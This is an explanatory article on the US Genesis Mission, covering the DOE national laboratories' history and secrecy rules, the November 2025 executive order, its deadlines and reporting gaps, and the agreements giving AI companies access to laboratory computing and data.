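# The Genesis Mission and the US national laboratories as a home for frontier AI

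## The Energy Department's laboratories and their AI work before 2025

The Genesis Mission is a United States government programme that combines the supercomputers and scientific data of the Department of Energy (DOE) with artificial intelligence (AI) models from private companies. President Donald Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and put DOE in charge. It is meant to speed up research in energy, basic science and national security. Most of the work takes place in DOE's 17 national laboratories, three of which design nuclear weapons. The programme therefore brings commercial AI into places where nuclear secrecy law has governed much of the work since the 1940s. This raises the question of who controls the programme and who outside it can see what happens in the laboratories.

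### The laboratories, their contractors and NNSA

DOE is a cabinet department under a civilian secretary appointed by the president. It sponsors more physical science than any other federal agency, and most of that science happens in the national laboratories, which vary in focus. Fermilab, outside Chicago, is a particle physics site, Idaho National Laboratory specialises in reactors, and Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, covers materials, computing and many other fields.

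At 16 of the 17 laboratories, the government owns the site and a contractor runs it, often a company that universities and engineering firms formed for the job. Federal staff run the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. The contractor at Los Alamos in New Mexico is Triad National Security, LLC, whose name appears at the bottom of *Super Intelligence*, a web page on the laboratory's AI work. DOE had about 14,000 civil servants in 2018, while its contractors had about 93,000 workers in a count from ten years earlier. A physicist who works on warheads at Los Alamos is therefore legally the employee of a private company, and DOE steers that physicist's work through a contract, a budget and a federal field office.

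Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore, in California, design the nuclear explosives in US weapons. Sandia, whose main site is in Albuquerque, engineers most of the other parts, such as the arming and firing systems. All three also do a great deal of ordinary science that their staff publish in journals. The two kinds of work overlap, and Nick Generous, a biologist at Los Alamos, told Nextgov/FCW for its summer 2024 report from the laboratory, *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch*, that people can also study national security problems at an unclassified level.

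The weapons laboratories answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that runs the weapons programme. Its administrator is also an under secretary of energy and reports to the secretary. Congress made the agency semi-autonomous, so within DOE its staff take direction only from the secretary and the administrator. DOE's Office of Science oversees most of the other laboratories.

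### Civilian control and secrecy since 1946

From 1942, the US Army Corps of Engineers ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. When the war ended, the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers hold the top posts in a permanent atomic agency, but many of the project's scientists lobbied against it. Congress passed a rival bill, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and on 1 January 1947 the Army transferred the laboratories, factories and bombs to the Atomic Energy Commission, a body of five civilians.

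The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear work under civilian control but did not make it open. It created Restricted Data, a class of nuclear information that is secret from the moment anyone produces it. Congress oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission through a single joint committee, which did much of its work in private. Civilian accountability can mean that civilians rather than soldiers give the orders, or that Congress, the courts and the public can see what officials do and correct it. The Act did much to establish the first kind but rather little for the second, and the two have remained separate questions since.

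The weapons programme then moved between several civilian agencies. Congress broke up the commission in 1974, giving the regulation of nuclear power to one new agency and weapons and energy research to another, the Energy Research and Development Administration. President Jimmy Carter merged the second agency into the new Department of Energy, which opened on 1 October 1977 under James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defence.

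Congress created NNSA after a spying scare. In 1999 officials publicly identified Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, as a suspect in the passing of warhead secrets to China. Some senators wanted to take nuclear security away from DOE altogether, but Congress compromised on a semi-autonomous agency inside the department, which began work in March 2000. Prosecutors later dropped all but one of the 59 charges against Lee, and the government and several news organisations paid him a $1.6 million settlement. The reform was a response to fears that secrets were getting out, and hardly anyone in the debate asked for more openness to the public.

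### Why the laboratories own supercomputers

The United States last conducted a nuclear explosive test in September 1992. Its warheads have aged since, and the weapons laboratories still have to tell the president each year whether the warheads would work. They do this through stockpile stewardship, which combines experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, records from past tests, and computer simulation. A useful simulation has to model in three dimensions how materials behave under extreme heat and pressure over tiny fractions of a second, so from the mid-1990s the Department of Energy (DOE) paid for increasingly large supercomputers. The science laboratories bought their own for climate, fusion and materials research. By September 2024, DOE owned the two fastest public supercomputers in the world, according to its *Request for Information on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security,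 and Technology* (2024).

The laboratories first used AI in this work to aid simulation. Nextgov/FCW described one such use at Los Alamos, which set up a new computer called Venado, with Nvidia chips, in April 2024. To simulate a material, a program needs to know how the energy of a group of atoms changes as they move. Calculating this accurately takes a lot of computing time, so researchers do the full calculation for a limited number of cases, train a machine-learning model on the results, and use the model's predictions in larger simulations. Galen Shipman, a computer scientist at the laboratory, told Nextgov/FCW that the new method was faster and more accurate than the traditional shortcut.

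Older statistical methods come with tools for estimating how wrong an answer might be, but Shipman acknowledged that deep neural networks did not: "It's not quite as bad as a black box, but it's pretty close." The laboratory worked around this by training several models on the same data and comparing their outputs. This is a sensible check, but models trained on the same data can all pick up its faults. That leaves a serious gap for people who must vouch for a warhead without testing it.

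The weapons and science sides of Los Alamos both funded Venado, and staff expected from the start to move part of the machine to classified work. They were also working on two language model projects for weapons scientists: a chatbot to search a repository of documents, and a model trained on weapons topics to help new recruits learn the field.

### Frontier models and their weights

Models like these are specialized, but the companies that matter to the Genesis Mission, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build general-purpose models that write, program and reason across most subjects. President Joe Biden's national security memorandum on AI of 24 October 2024, published in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, defines a frontier AI model as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance" on public benchmarks or similar assessments. The performance required to meet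 this definition rises as the field advances, so a frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one by the end of 2026.

A developer trains such a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through a network and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. Executive Order 14110, Biden's AI order of October 2023, defines a weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs" (Federal Register, 2023). Training is very expensive, but anyone who has the finished weights and suitable computers can run the model without paying to train it again. The 2024 memorandum therefore counts weights among what it calls critical technical artifacts, meaning information that would greatly lower an outsider's cost of recreating or using a model.

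A laboratory can use a company's model in two basic ways. Its scientists can send questions to the company's data centre, so the company keeps the weights but the questions leave the laboratory. Alternatively, the company can put a copy of the weights on a computer inside the laboratory's security fence. This keeps secret information on site, but the company has to trust the government with its most valuable property. Under DOE's guidance in 2024, staff were told to keep non-public information out of prompts to commercial systems, which made the first option unsuitable for weapons work.

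### FASST, the plan of 2024

Before Genesis, DOE had its own large AI plan, Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). Deputy Secretary David Turk announced it at a conference in Washington on 7 May 2024. Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024) reports that Turk asked the audience to imagine a counterpart to ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry".

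*DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence*, published on 16 July 2024, gave details of the Department of Energy's plan. The department would prepare data from its large shared instruments for AI training and build a new generation of energy-efficient AI supercomputers. Researchers, including the 40,000 scientists at the national laboratories, would use both to develop foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. The announcement gave new battery materials, smarter electricity grids and fusion as examples, and also cited national security.

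FASST needed money from Congress and did not get it. The bipartisan Department of Energy AI Act would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, according to Utility Dive, but Congress did not pass it before the session ended. DOE asked the public for ideas in September 2024, with a deadline in November, and its *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI* (2024) reopened the comment period in December. When Biden left office in January 2025, FASST was still largely a roadmap and a consultation.

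The Genesis Mission kept the idea behind FASST and some of its wording. In 2024 DOE promised "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems", and Los Alamos National Laboratory's current website describes the Genesis Mission as an effort to build "the world's most powerful integrated science discovery platform". A change in who builds the models may matter more than this resemblance. Under FASST, DOE and its laboratories were to develop scientific models themselves, with companies and universities as partners. By early 2025 laboratory scientists were trying out models the companies had already built. Los Alamos went first, with an OpenAI partnership in July 2024. On 28 February 2025 more than a thousand scientists at nine laboratories spent a day testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic on problems from their own fields. A single day of trials can't show whether a model makes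 research faster, but it gave scientists access to frontier AI much more cheaply than building it would have.

### Testing models for nuclear risk

The Biden administration also directed DOE to find out whether AI models could help someone build a weapon. Section 4.1(b) of Executive Order 14110 gave the energy secretary 270 days to draw up a plan for evaluation tools and testbeds. At a minimum, the tools had to detect outputs that could pose nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy-security threats. The order limited this work to "guarding against these threats" and also required the secretary to develop guardrails that reduce them.

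The memorandum of October 2024 went further and put NNSA in the lead on nuclear and radiological risk. There is a good reason for that choice. To judge whether a model's answer about bomb design is dangerous nonsense or just dangerous, an examiner has to know the right answer, and the people who know it mostly work in the weapons complex. Biden's instructions came with a timetable:

- Within 120 days, DOE was to seek the capability to test models quickly and systematically, with both classified and unclassified tests, some of them using Restricted Data. This included automated tests, an interface for human experts to probe a model, and the technical and legal means to move companies' models securely into government facilities.
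- Within 180 days, it was to use that capability on a frontier model and finish the first evaluation no more than 30 days after NNSA received the model. Testers were to examine it as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training that might make it more capable.
- Within 270 days, and every year after that, it was to send the president an assessment with its findings and any corrective action it advised.

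All three deadlines fell after 20 January 2025, the day Biden left office and Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The testing continued after the revocation. The May 2026 version of the Department of Energy's general web page on AI, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), still listed adversarial testing against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

The annual assessment goes to the president through the national security adviser, and the instruction does not require anyone to publish any part of it. This is civilian control as it was understood in 1946. Some of the secrecy is unavoidable, because a full account of what a model gets right about nuclear weapons would itself be a guide to nuclear weapons. A statement listing only which models NNSA had tested and whether they passed would be much harder to misuse.

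The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) lists what the memorandum required of the department. Safety testing of frontier models comes first, and a later item is the design of large facilities to "harness frontier AI for scientific research and intelligence analysis". A year before Genesis began, DOE was to both test the companies' models and use them.

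### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

DOE documents from late 2026 use a different vocabulary for AI. On 22 September 2026, the day of a speech to the United Nations General Assembly, Trump announced that official documents would refer to AI as "super intelligence", as Walker (2026) reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. He then polled his followers on social media, with "superior intelligence" as the other option, and signed the order on 29 September. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

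Until Congress adopts a new definition, "superintelligence" means what "artificial intelligence" did. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's definition, which points to the existing definition of artificial intelligence in federal law: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. AI companies, however, usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. The label on a DOE page therefore doesn't show how capable a model is. DOE also uses the label inconsistently. In one DOE announcement of Genesis awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", Giella found that half of the 12 Office of Science projects still had "AI" in their names. Los Alamos presented Venado in 2024 as a machine for AI, and now describes it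 on its website as a platform "optimized for SI".

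## What the executive order of November 2025 requires

Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), on 24 November 2025. It fills about five pages of the Federal Register. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can direct how a department uses the powers and money Congress has already granted, but it can't add to either. Most of this order is a list of tasks for the energy secretary, Chris Wright, with six deadlines spread over a year.

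### Who leads

Section 2 makes the secretary responsible for the mission inside DOE and allows a senior political appointee to run it day to day. Wright picked Darío Gil, the under secretary for science and a former IBM research executive, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides "general leadership", which in practice means issuing guidance and coordinating other agencies through the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body for science policy.

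This split lets both offices claim the mission. DOE's launch announcement presented it as the department's own, while the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) described it as "led by the White House". DOE probably has the stronger claim, since it has the laboratories and the supercomputers.

The order keeps the 1946 arrangement of civilian control, since Wright, Gil and Kratsios are all civilians. It does not mention NNSA, although it includes "national security sites" among the resources the mission will combine. Because NNSA is semi-autonomous, Gil has no direct authority over its staff. Bringing in the weapons laboratories therefore depends on Wright and on Brandon Williams, the NNSA administrator, who publicly backed the mission on the day it began.

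### What the Platform must provide

Section 3 tells the secretary to build and operate the American Science and Security Platform, the shared system on which the mission runs. As far as is practicable and lawful, it must provide six things:

- Computing power from the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud services, on a scale that can train large models, run them and carry out simulations.
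- AI frameworks for modelling and analysis, including agents, which are programs that use a model to work through many steps of a task by themselves. The agents are to explore possible designs, assess experimental results and automate research work.
- Software tools for prediction, simulation and improving designs.
- Foundation models for particular scientific fields.
- Secure access to data, including companies' proprietary data, federal and open datasets, and synthetic data that DOE's computers generate.
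- Tools for experiments and manufacturing that AI can direct or assist.

Nothing in this list requires a frontier model. The order's opening section describes training scientific models on federal data, which was also the plan under FASST, and the order includes companies mainly as partners that can offer computing and expertise. The Platform that DOE showed in July 2026 relied more heavily on companies. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) describes a Model Access Gateway, where a scientist picks a model, generates a digital key and starts work without waiting for a purchase. The choice includes frontier models, which have become one of the Platform's main attractions although the order barely provides for them.

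The Department of Energy's slides *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (27 March 2026) list three groups building the system. The American Science Cloud connects computers, data stores and scientific instruments. The Transformational AI Models Consortium prepares data and writes reusable software for models and agents, and NNSA funds its own teams to work alongside both. The cloud's design has a security layer that checks users' identity and permissions and allots their computing time. Services for finding data, adapting models and running simulations sit behind that layer, and agents coordinate long jobs. The computing happens on laboratory machines or commercial clouds, and the design includes closed-off secure enclaves for sensitive work.

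### The case for a single platform

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) calls the Platform a "closed-loop" system for experiments, in which a model proposes an experiment, a robotic laboratory carries it out, and the results go back to the model, which proposes the next one. The loop works only if the model, the data, the computer and the instruments are connected. At DOE they may belong to different laboratories, each with its own accounts and rules. Gina Tourassi, who oversees computing at Oak Ridge, told FedScoop that giving every partner a single sign-on had been both an administrative and a technical challenge.

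Other agencies also hold data that they lack the computers to exploit. For example, the White House says the Department of Veterans Affairs plans to use DOE supercomputers to train models on health records and genetic data, so that doctors can spot disease earlier. In Zhang's *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (2026), Gil also argues from the example of DOE's own Exascale Computing Project, which produced the first US exascale computer in 2022. He considers the project a success, but says it focused too much on the department's computing office and less on what physicists, chemists and biologists would do with the machines.

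The argument for sharing is good, but it doesn't show that AI will help in every field. Gil told the same audience that some problems lack suitable data and others need methods that don't exist yet. The best candidates are problems where a model keeps improving as it grows and trains on more data. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory, for instance, told Gil they had found this pattern in a physics model that drew on 300 petabytes of data from the laboratory's particle collider.

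The order also calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Wright added the Apollo programme, and members of the administration compared Genesis to both in scale, as McKenzie (2025) reported for the American Institute of Physics. The Manhattan Project comparison fits the laboratories' origins but not how Genesis works. The Manhattan Project had one goal, and the Army spent about $2 billion on it in wartime money, whereas Genesis has dozens of goals, civilian managers and no budget in the order. The Manhattan Project is also an awkward model for a programme that needs votes in Congress, because most members of Congress at the time did not know what it was for.

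### Challenges and partners

Section 4 determines what the Platform is for. Wright had to propose at least 20 scientific and technical challenges of national importance, covering advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors. Kratsios would then work with other agencies to expand the list, which the secretary reviews every year. Section 4 does not name weapons as an area, but its wording allows areas beyond those it names, and the challenges that the White House announced in July 2026 include faster design and testing of nuclear weapon components.

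The rules for companies and other outside partners are in section 5(c). It allows several kinds of arrangement, including cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), the standard contracts for joint work between a laboratory and a company. Each partnership must protect federal research assets and "maximize public benefit". The secretary must also:

- write standard agreements for joint research, data use and model sharing;
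- set clear policies on who owns, licenses and sells what the mission produces, including inventions that come out of AI-directed experiments;
- impose uniform and strict rules on data access and cybersecurity, covering classification, privacy and export controls;
- set up procedures for vetting everyone who seeks access to the mission's resources.

These are sensible requirements, and the one on inventions could matter a great deal if an AI agent designs a valuable material on a government computer using a company's model. But section 5(c) has no deadlines. DOE announced initial agreements with 24 companies in December 2025, within weeks of the order, but in late March its slides still listed drafting intellectual property language for "lightweight agreements" as a job for the model consortium, and a group of experts was still working on user vetting. Section 5(c) also doesn't require DOE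 to choose partners by competition or publish the agreements, and it has no specific rule on where a company's model weights may be kept or who may copy them.

### The deadlines and the public evidence

The order sets its deadlines in days from 24 November 2025. The table lists them as calendar dates, along with what DOE had shown publicly by early December 2026.

| Due date | The secretary's task | Public evidence |
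|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | Send Kratsios at least 20 challenges | A list of 26, which DOE published on 12 February |
| 22 February 2026 (90 days) | Identify computing, storage and networking resources | A partial list |
| 24 March 2026 (120 days) | Identify the first data and models, and plan how to add outside datasets securely | None that DOE finished on time |
| 22 July 2026 (240 days) | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities | None found |
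| 21 August 2026 (270 days) | Seek to demonstrate a first working capability on at least one challenge | A recorded demonstration on 22 July |
| 24 November 2026 (one year) | Report to the president | A fact sheet, but no report |

The challenge list came out 20 days after the January deadline, but the order only required Wright to send it to Kratsios by then, and he may have done so on time. If so, Kratsios's 30 days to review it and coordinate an expanded version ended on 22 February. Five months later, the White House announced a broader set of challenges, with more than 15 agencies taking part.

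The closest public equivalent to the February inventory is a pair of tables in the Department of Energy slides. They list 17 initial partners in the American Science Cloud, including the computing centres at Oak Ridge and Argonne and DOE's high-speed research network. None of the 17 is at a weapons laboratory. This is consistent with NNSA's teams working separately, but it means outsiders lack an overall picture of the computing available to the mission.

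There is more reason to doubt that DOE met the March deadline. In February, Gil said teams were on track and described exercises in which they used AI to attack and defend their own systems (FedScoop, *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, 2026). But three days after the deadline, the slides said experts were still devising the plan for cybersecurity and user vetting. That plan may be broader than the one the order asked for, but it's hard to see how DOE could have had a complete plan for bringing in outside data securely while the security rules were unfinished. Preparing the data has also taken a long time. In November, Gil said it still needed a "huge amount of effort" (Wilkinson, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, 2026).

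DOE may well have reviewed its robotic laboratories by July without announcing it. Its main page on the mission, *The Genesis Mission* (2025), last updated on 18 September 2026, does not list a review.

The demonstration deadline is the easiest to count as met, since DOE held the demonstration a month early. After several delays, the audience in Washington watched a video, and some told FedScoop they were disappointed not to see the system running live. The video showed a scientific workflow that combined several tools, but FedScoop did not link it to a particular challenge. The order only required DOE to "seek to demonstrate" a capability, subject to available money, so a recording probably satisfies it. The recording is weaker evidence that scientists could use the Platform by August. In September, DOE's main page still described the Platform as something the mission "is building".

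### The annual report

Section 6 requires the secretary to report every year to the president, through Kratsios and the head of the White House budget office. The report must cover whether the Platform works, how well it connects the laboratories and other partners, who uses it, what the research has achieved, what the partnerships with companies have produced, and what further powers or support the mission needs. The report would answer most questions an outsider might ask about Genesis, but the order doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to Congress.

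The first report was due on 24 November 2026. The Department of Energy published a fact sheet that day, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), but no published report had appeared by early December. Wright may have sent the report to the White House privately, which is all the order requires. The fact sheet is a poor substitute because its headline figures count research inputs, such as projects, institutions and companies' contributions, while section 6 requires the report to cover "measurable scientific advances", publications and prototypes.

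Secrecy doesn't justify keeping all of this private. A count of users or a list of published papers would reveal no weapons secrets, and DOE could put anything sensitive in an annex. Congress has other ways to learn about the programme. Gil told Wilkinson that he has been giving the relevant committees details, demonstrations and technical help. Those briefings are useful, but the official giving them is also asking the committees for money.

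### Security without model safety

The order has many provisions on security but nothing specific on whether the models are safe. The word "safety" does not appear in it. Its rules on vetting, classification and cybersecurity are meant to keep out people who should not have access to the Platform. A safety evaluation would test what an authorised user could do with a model, or what an agent might do by itself once it controls laboratory equipment. Agents are to do more under Genesis, including in biotechnology, but the order has no instruction like the one in Biden's 2023 order to build evaluation tools. Section 6 also does not require the secretary to report accidents, security breaches or misuse.

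Department of Energy (DOE) slides show teams for "Model Evaluation" and "Safety and Security" in the model consortium, next to one for "AI Self Improvement". The slides don't describe what the teams test for, and the executive order would not stop DOE from closing the teams or withholding their findings.

*The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, treats the problem as part of a wider gap in the rules on biological research. In May 2025 Trump ordered new rules for dangerous biological research, including a replacement for the withdrawn policy on research that could make pathogens more harmful. Several of those rules were unfinished when Genesis began. The commentary also considers a private scientist who takes a federal model or dataset and does the laboratory work independently. Federal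 rules clearly cover research that the government funds, but they might not cover that scientist at all. Sokhansanj and Arnold hope Genesis will push the government to finish the rules, though nothing in the order makes progress on either depend on the other.

### Legal force and money

Section 7 contains the limits that most executive orders carry. Officials must follow existing law and can spend only what Congress provides. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so neither a university that DOE shuts out of the Platform nor a citizen who wants to see the annual report could sue under it. If Wright misses a deadline, it is up to the president to act.

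Sokhansanj and Arnold therefore see the order as mostly a plan for coordination. In their reading, the first-year tasks have DOE take stock of what it has and show what it can do with existing tools, while the full system depends on Congress, other agencies and companies. They also note that the order leaves open who may use the Platform and whether it will serve science broadly or mainly national security.

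Their claim that the order directs only DOE to take specific actions is slightly too strong, since the order also gives Kratsios several tasks. But they are right that it places few demands on other agencies. Participating agencies "shall use the Platform" within their own missions and budgets, but the order doesn't require any of them to participate. This has mattered less so far than might be expected, as DOE counted 20 participating agencies by November 2026.

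The lack of money has been a bigger constraint. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that Congress had already given DOE $150 million, through September 2026, to organise scientific data and build "self-improving" AI models, work that closely matches the order. But Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, notes that Genesis began without extra funding and describes it as a redirection of DOE resources. Gil told Wilkinson that Genesis would take a decade and could not reach its intended scale "without Congress making it their own". A law would also give the programme some protection from a change of president, since Trump's successor could revoke the order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's.

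## The agreements with AI companies

Because money is short, Genesis relies on companies for much of what it offers scientists. On 18 December 2025 Wright, Gil and Kratsios met industry representatives at the White House, and DOE announced that 24 organisations had signed memoranda of understanding. These are statements of intent, and joint work on a particular project needs a further agreement in which the parties settle who owns a model and who may train on laboratory data.

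### Who signed

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists most of the best-known American AI companies, though not Meta. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI build general-purpose models. NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Cerebras and Groq design chips, while Amazon Web Services, Oracle, CoreWeave, IBM, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Armada sell computers or rent out computing power. Palantir makes data-analysis software and Accenture is a consultancy. Periodic Labs, Radical AI and Project Prometheus are young companies that apply AI to science and engineering, and DrivenData and XPRIZE run prize competitions.

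Each signatory either had answered a DOE request for information or already had a project with the department and its laboratories. Power Magazine's *DOE’s ‘Genesis Mission’ Enlists AI to Double U.S. Research Productivity* describes one such project, in which Amazon and Idaho National Laboratory built a prototype tool to help engineers design nuclear reactors. Radical AI had no active project with DOE when it signed, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*.

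### What the AI developers offered

Google made the most detailed offer. In *Google DeepMind Supports U.S. Department of Energy on Genesis*, Kohli and Lue promised scientists at all 17 laboratories early access to the company's research tools. The first was AI co-scientist, a group of agents that reads the literature and proposes hypotheses. Three more were due in early 2026: AlphaEvolve, which designs algorithms; AlphaGenome, which interprets DNA; and the WeatherNext family of forecasting models. The laboratories could also use Gemini for Government, Google's general-purpose model in a version for public agencies.

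In July 2026 Google valued its support at $40 million in cloud credits and tokens, the units used to measure how much a developer uses a model. Kohli and Narain (2026), in *Accelerating the frontiers of scientific discovery*, write that the support includes science tools for winners of Genesis awards and a year of Gemini for Government for tens of thousands of laboratory staff. They also report that Gemini cut the time needed to calibrate a microscope at the National Laboratory of the Rockies from over 90 minutes to about 13. That is a useful saving, but the figures come from Google and cover only one task. When the free year ends, DOE will have to pay for the tool, negotiate another gift, or take it away from staff who have come to rely on it.

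OpenAI announced fewer new products but had already done more inside the laboratories. Its *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) suggests fusion as an area for joint work. By then the company had put its models on Venado at Los Alamos for researchers from all three weapons laboratories. It had also worked with Los Alamos on ways to measure how safely scientists can use AI at the laboratory bench.

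Anthropic offered its model, Claude, and a team of engineers for a multi-year programme, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic Partners with DOE to Advance Scientific Discovery Using AI*. The work would cover energy, biology and scientific productivity, and draw on fifty years of DOE data. DOE's announcement has no details of what Microsoft, NVIDIA, xAI or Palantir would provide.

### What a memorandum commits anyone to

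The memoranda probably commit the signatories to very little. Kratsios called them "24 new research partnerships", but DOE described the signatories more modestly as "organizations interested in collaborating". OpenAI describes its memorandum as a framework for sharing information that could lead to later agreements defining and governing each project. The texts differ. Joseph Krause, the chief executive of Radical AI, told FedScoop that the company "went back and forth" over its memorandum to make it fit the company's work on automated experiments.

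Signing a memorandum with DOE did not secure a company's position. Anthropic had signed one, but in 2026 the government moved to remove Anthropic's models from federal agencies. Companies also did not need a memorandum to gain access, since OpenAI's models were running at Los Alamos before it signed. The usual account, in which a company moves from a memorandum to a CRADA and then to working access, therefore oversimplifies what happened.

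A memorandum gives a company a regular channel to DOE officials, which may be worth having. OpenAI announced its memorandum on the same day that it sent the White House science office recommendations on national science policy. It argued that access to frontier models was essential for discovery.

### The consortium and the funding call

DOE soon gave companies two more ways to take part in the Genesis Mission. One was the Genesis Mission Consortium, launched on 9 February 2026, a membership body that matches partners, promotes funding calls and runs working groups on models, data, computing and robotics. DOE's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) names TechWerx as the consortium's administrator. TechWerx is a DOE-supported hub run by RTI International, a research institute.

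By 22 July the consortium included 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies, alongside the 17 national laboratories and five other NNSA sites. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that day that members had pledged more than $800 million. The total combines direct funding with computing credits, access to models and staff expertise, and DOE did not give a figure for each. The breakdown matters because a laboratory can spend cash on whatever it needs but can use credits only for the donor's own products, usually at a price the donor sets.

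On 17 March DOE also invited research teams to compete for $293.76 million. Small teams could ask for $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, and large teams for roughly $6 million to $15 million over three years. DOE encouraged teams to recruit companies and required every large team to include one, along with either a national laboratory or one of DOE's shared scientific facilities. Small teams needed partners from two of three groups: laboratories, industry, and universities or nonprofits.

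Lockwood writes that proposals "essentially must include an industry collaborator". This is true for large teams, but the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) confirms that a university and a laboratory could apply together without a company. Lockwood also describes the letters of commitment required from collaborators as legally binding, unlike the looser letters of support in earlier calls. The evidence for this is mixed. Mississippi State University's *Genesis Mission*, a summary for its researchers, lists letters of commitment from every participating institution as a requirement for large teams. But a template letter in MIT's *DE-FOA-0003612 The Genesis Mission* has the collaborator write only that "it is my intent to collaborate". Lockwood may have had a stricter letter in mind. Either way, a company's firm financial obligations probably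 begin when its team signs an award.

The call offered companies little money. DOE expected the companies in a team to receive no more than about 20% of the team's budget in total. A company that took funding also had to pay at least 20% of its own research costs, or 50% for demonstrations and commercial applications. In a $750,000 research project, for example, a single company could receive up to $150,000 and would have to add at least $37,500. A company could also join without funding or cost sharing if it made an intellectual contribution.

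Sums like these matter little to a frontier developer, and Lockwood finds it unclear what companies would gain by taking part. The terms for these projects suggest some possible benefits.

### Who pays and who owns the results

In an ordinary CRADA, the laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but can't give the company money. The company covers its own costs and sometimes pays part of the laboratory's. The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) adapts this model for teams that win Genesis awards. The team's lead institution signs a funding agreement with DOE. A company that works with a laboratory signs a "bridge agreement" with the laboratory's contractor, under the same law that authorises CRADAs. No money passes between the company and the contractor, because DOE pays the laboratory directly.

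DOE posted these samples on 2 July, and its records list a revised version from 20 July. The 2 July terms cover only unclassified research and give companies no access to classified information, so they do not govern OpenAI's installation at Los Alamos. They are also not the terms of the December memoranda.

A company may own the inventions it makes with Genesis funding. In return, the government receives a permanent, free licence to use them, and products based on them must be made substantially in the United States unless DOE agrees otherwise. If the company fails to put an invention to use, DOE can require it to license the invention to someone else. The laboratory's contractor handles its own inventions under its contract with DOE. But it must offer the company an option to negotiate an exclusive licence to them in an agreed field, and that option could be worth far more to the company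 than its share of the grant.

Model weights are more complicated. Project teams often start with a company's general-purpose model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on specialised data. The template has three arrangements for the weights that result:

- Whoever does the fine-tuning owns the new weights, subject to the licence on the original model.
- The laboratory and the company own them jointly.
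- The company owns the weights, the laboratory owns the model's architecture and training code, and each licenses its part to the other for the project and for government purposes.

None of these gives the laboratory ownership of the original model. Under the Department of Energy template, the right to use a partner's existing models lasts only for the project unless the parties sign a separate licence. A laboratory could therefore own a fine-tuned model and lose the right to run it when the project ends. Laboratories that want to keep using the model should negotiate that licence before the project starts, while the company still wants something from them.

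The template also adds some of the model safety requirements missing from the executive order. If a model could help someone design a pathogen or chemical weapon, or attack critical infrastructure, the partners must try to provoke dangerous outputs and assess its safety before releasing it. They must also keep training logs and report security incidents to each other.

### Whether companies can train on laboratory data

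Under the Department of Energy template, a partner may use a laboratory's existing data only for the project. Laboratory staff may send project material only to outside AI services that both partners have approved and that have controls to stop the provider from keeping the material or training on it.

The rules are looser for material that a project creates. Each partner may use the new datasets, prompts and outputs for "internal, non-commercial R&D". A developer might argue that this covers experiments on its next general-purpose model, even if it plans to sell the finished model. The template requires the partners to coordinate before anyone commercialises project material, but it doesn't settle whether training such a model counts as commercial use.

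The line between old and new data is also unclear. One standard project task is to clean and organise scientific data for AI. The original dataset would belong to the laboratory, but the cleaned version could count as project material, which the company may use more freely. DOE could add a sentence to the agreements barring partners from training general-purpose models on project data without its consent.

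Companies can learn a lot from the laboratories without taking any data. At the one-day trial in February 2025, laboratory scientists gave the developers structured feedback. OpenAI says the purpose was to inform future systems, and that it works with researchers to find out where its models fall short. Few customers can provide a thousand experts to test a model on unsolved problems in fusion or materials science. Scientists may get better tools as a result, but so will everyone else who buys the next model, and the developer keeps the revenue.

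### Public benefit and private gain

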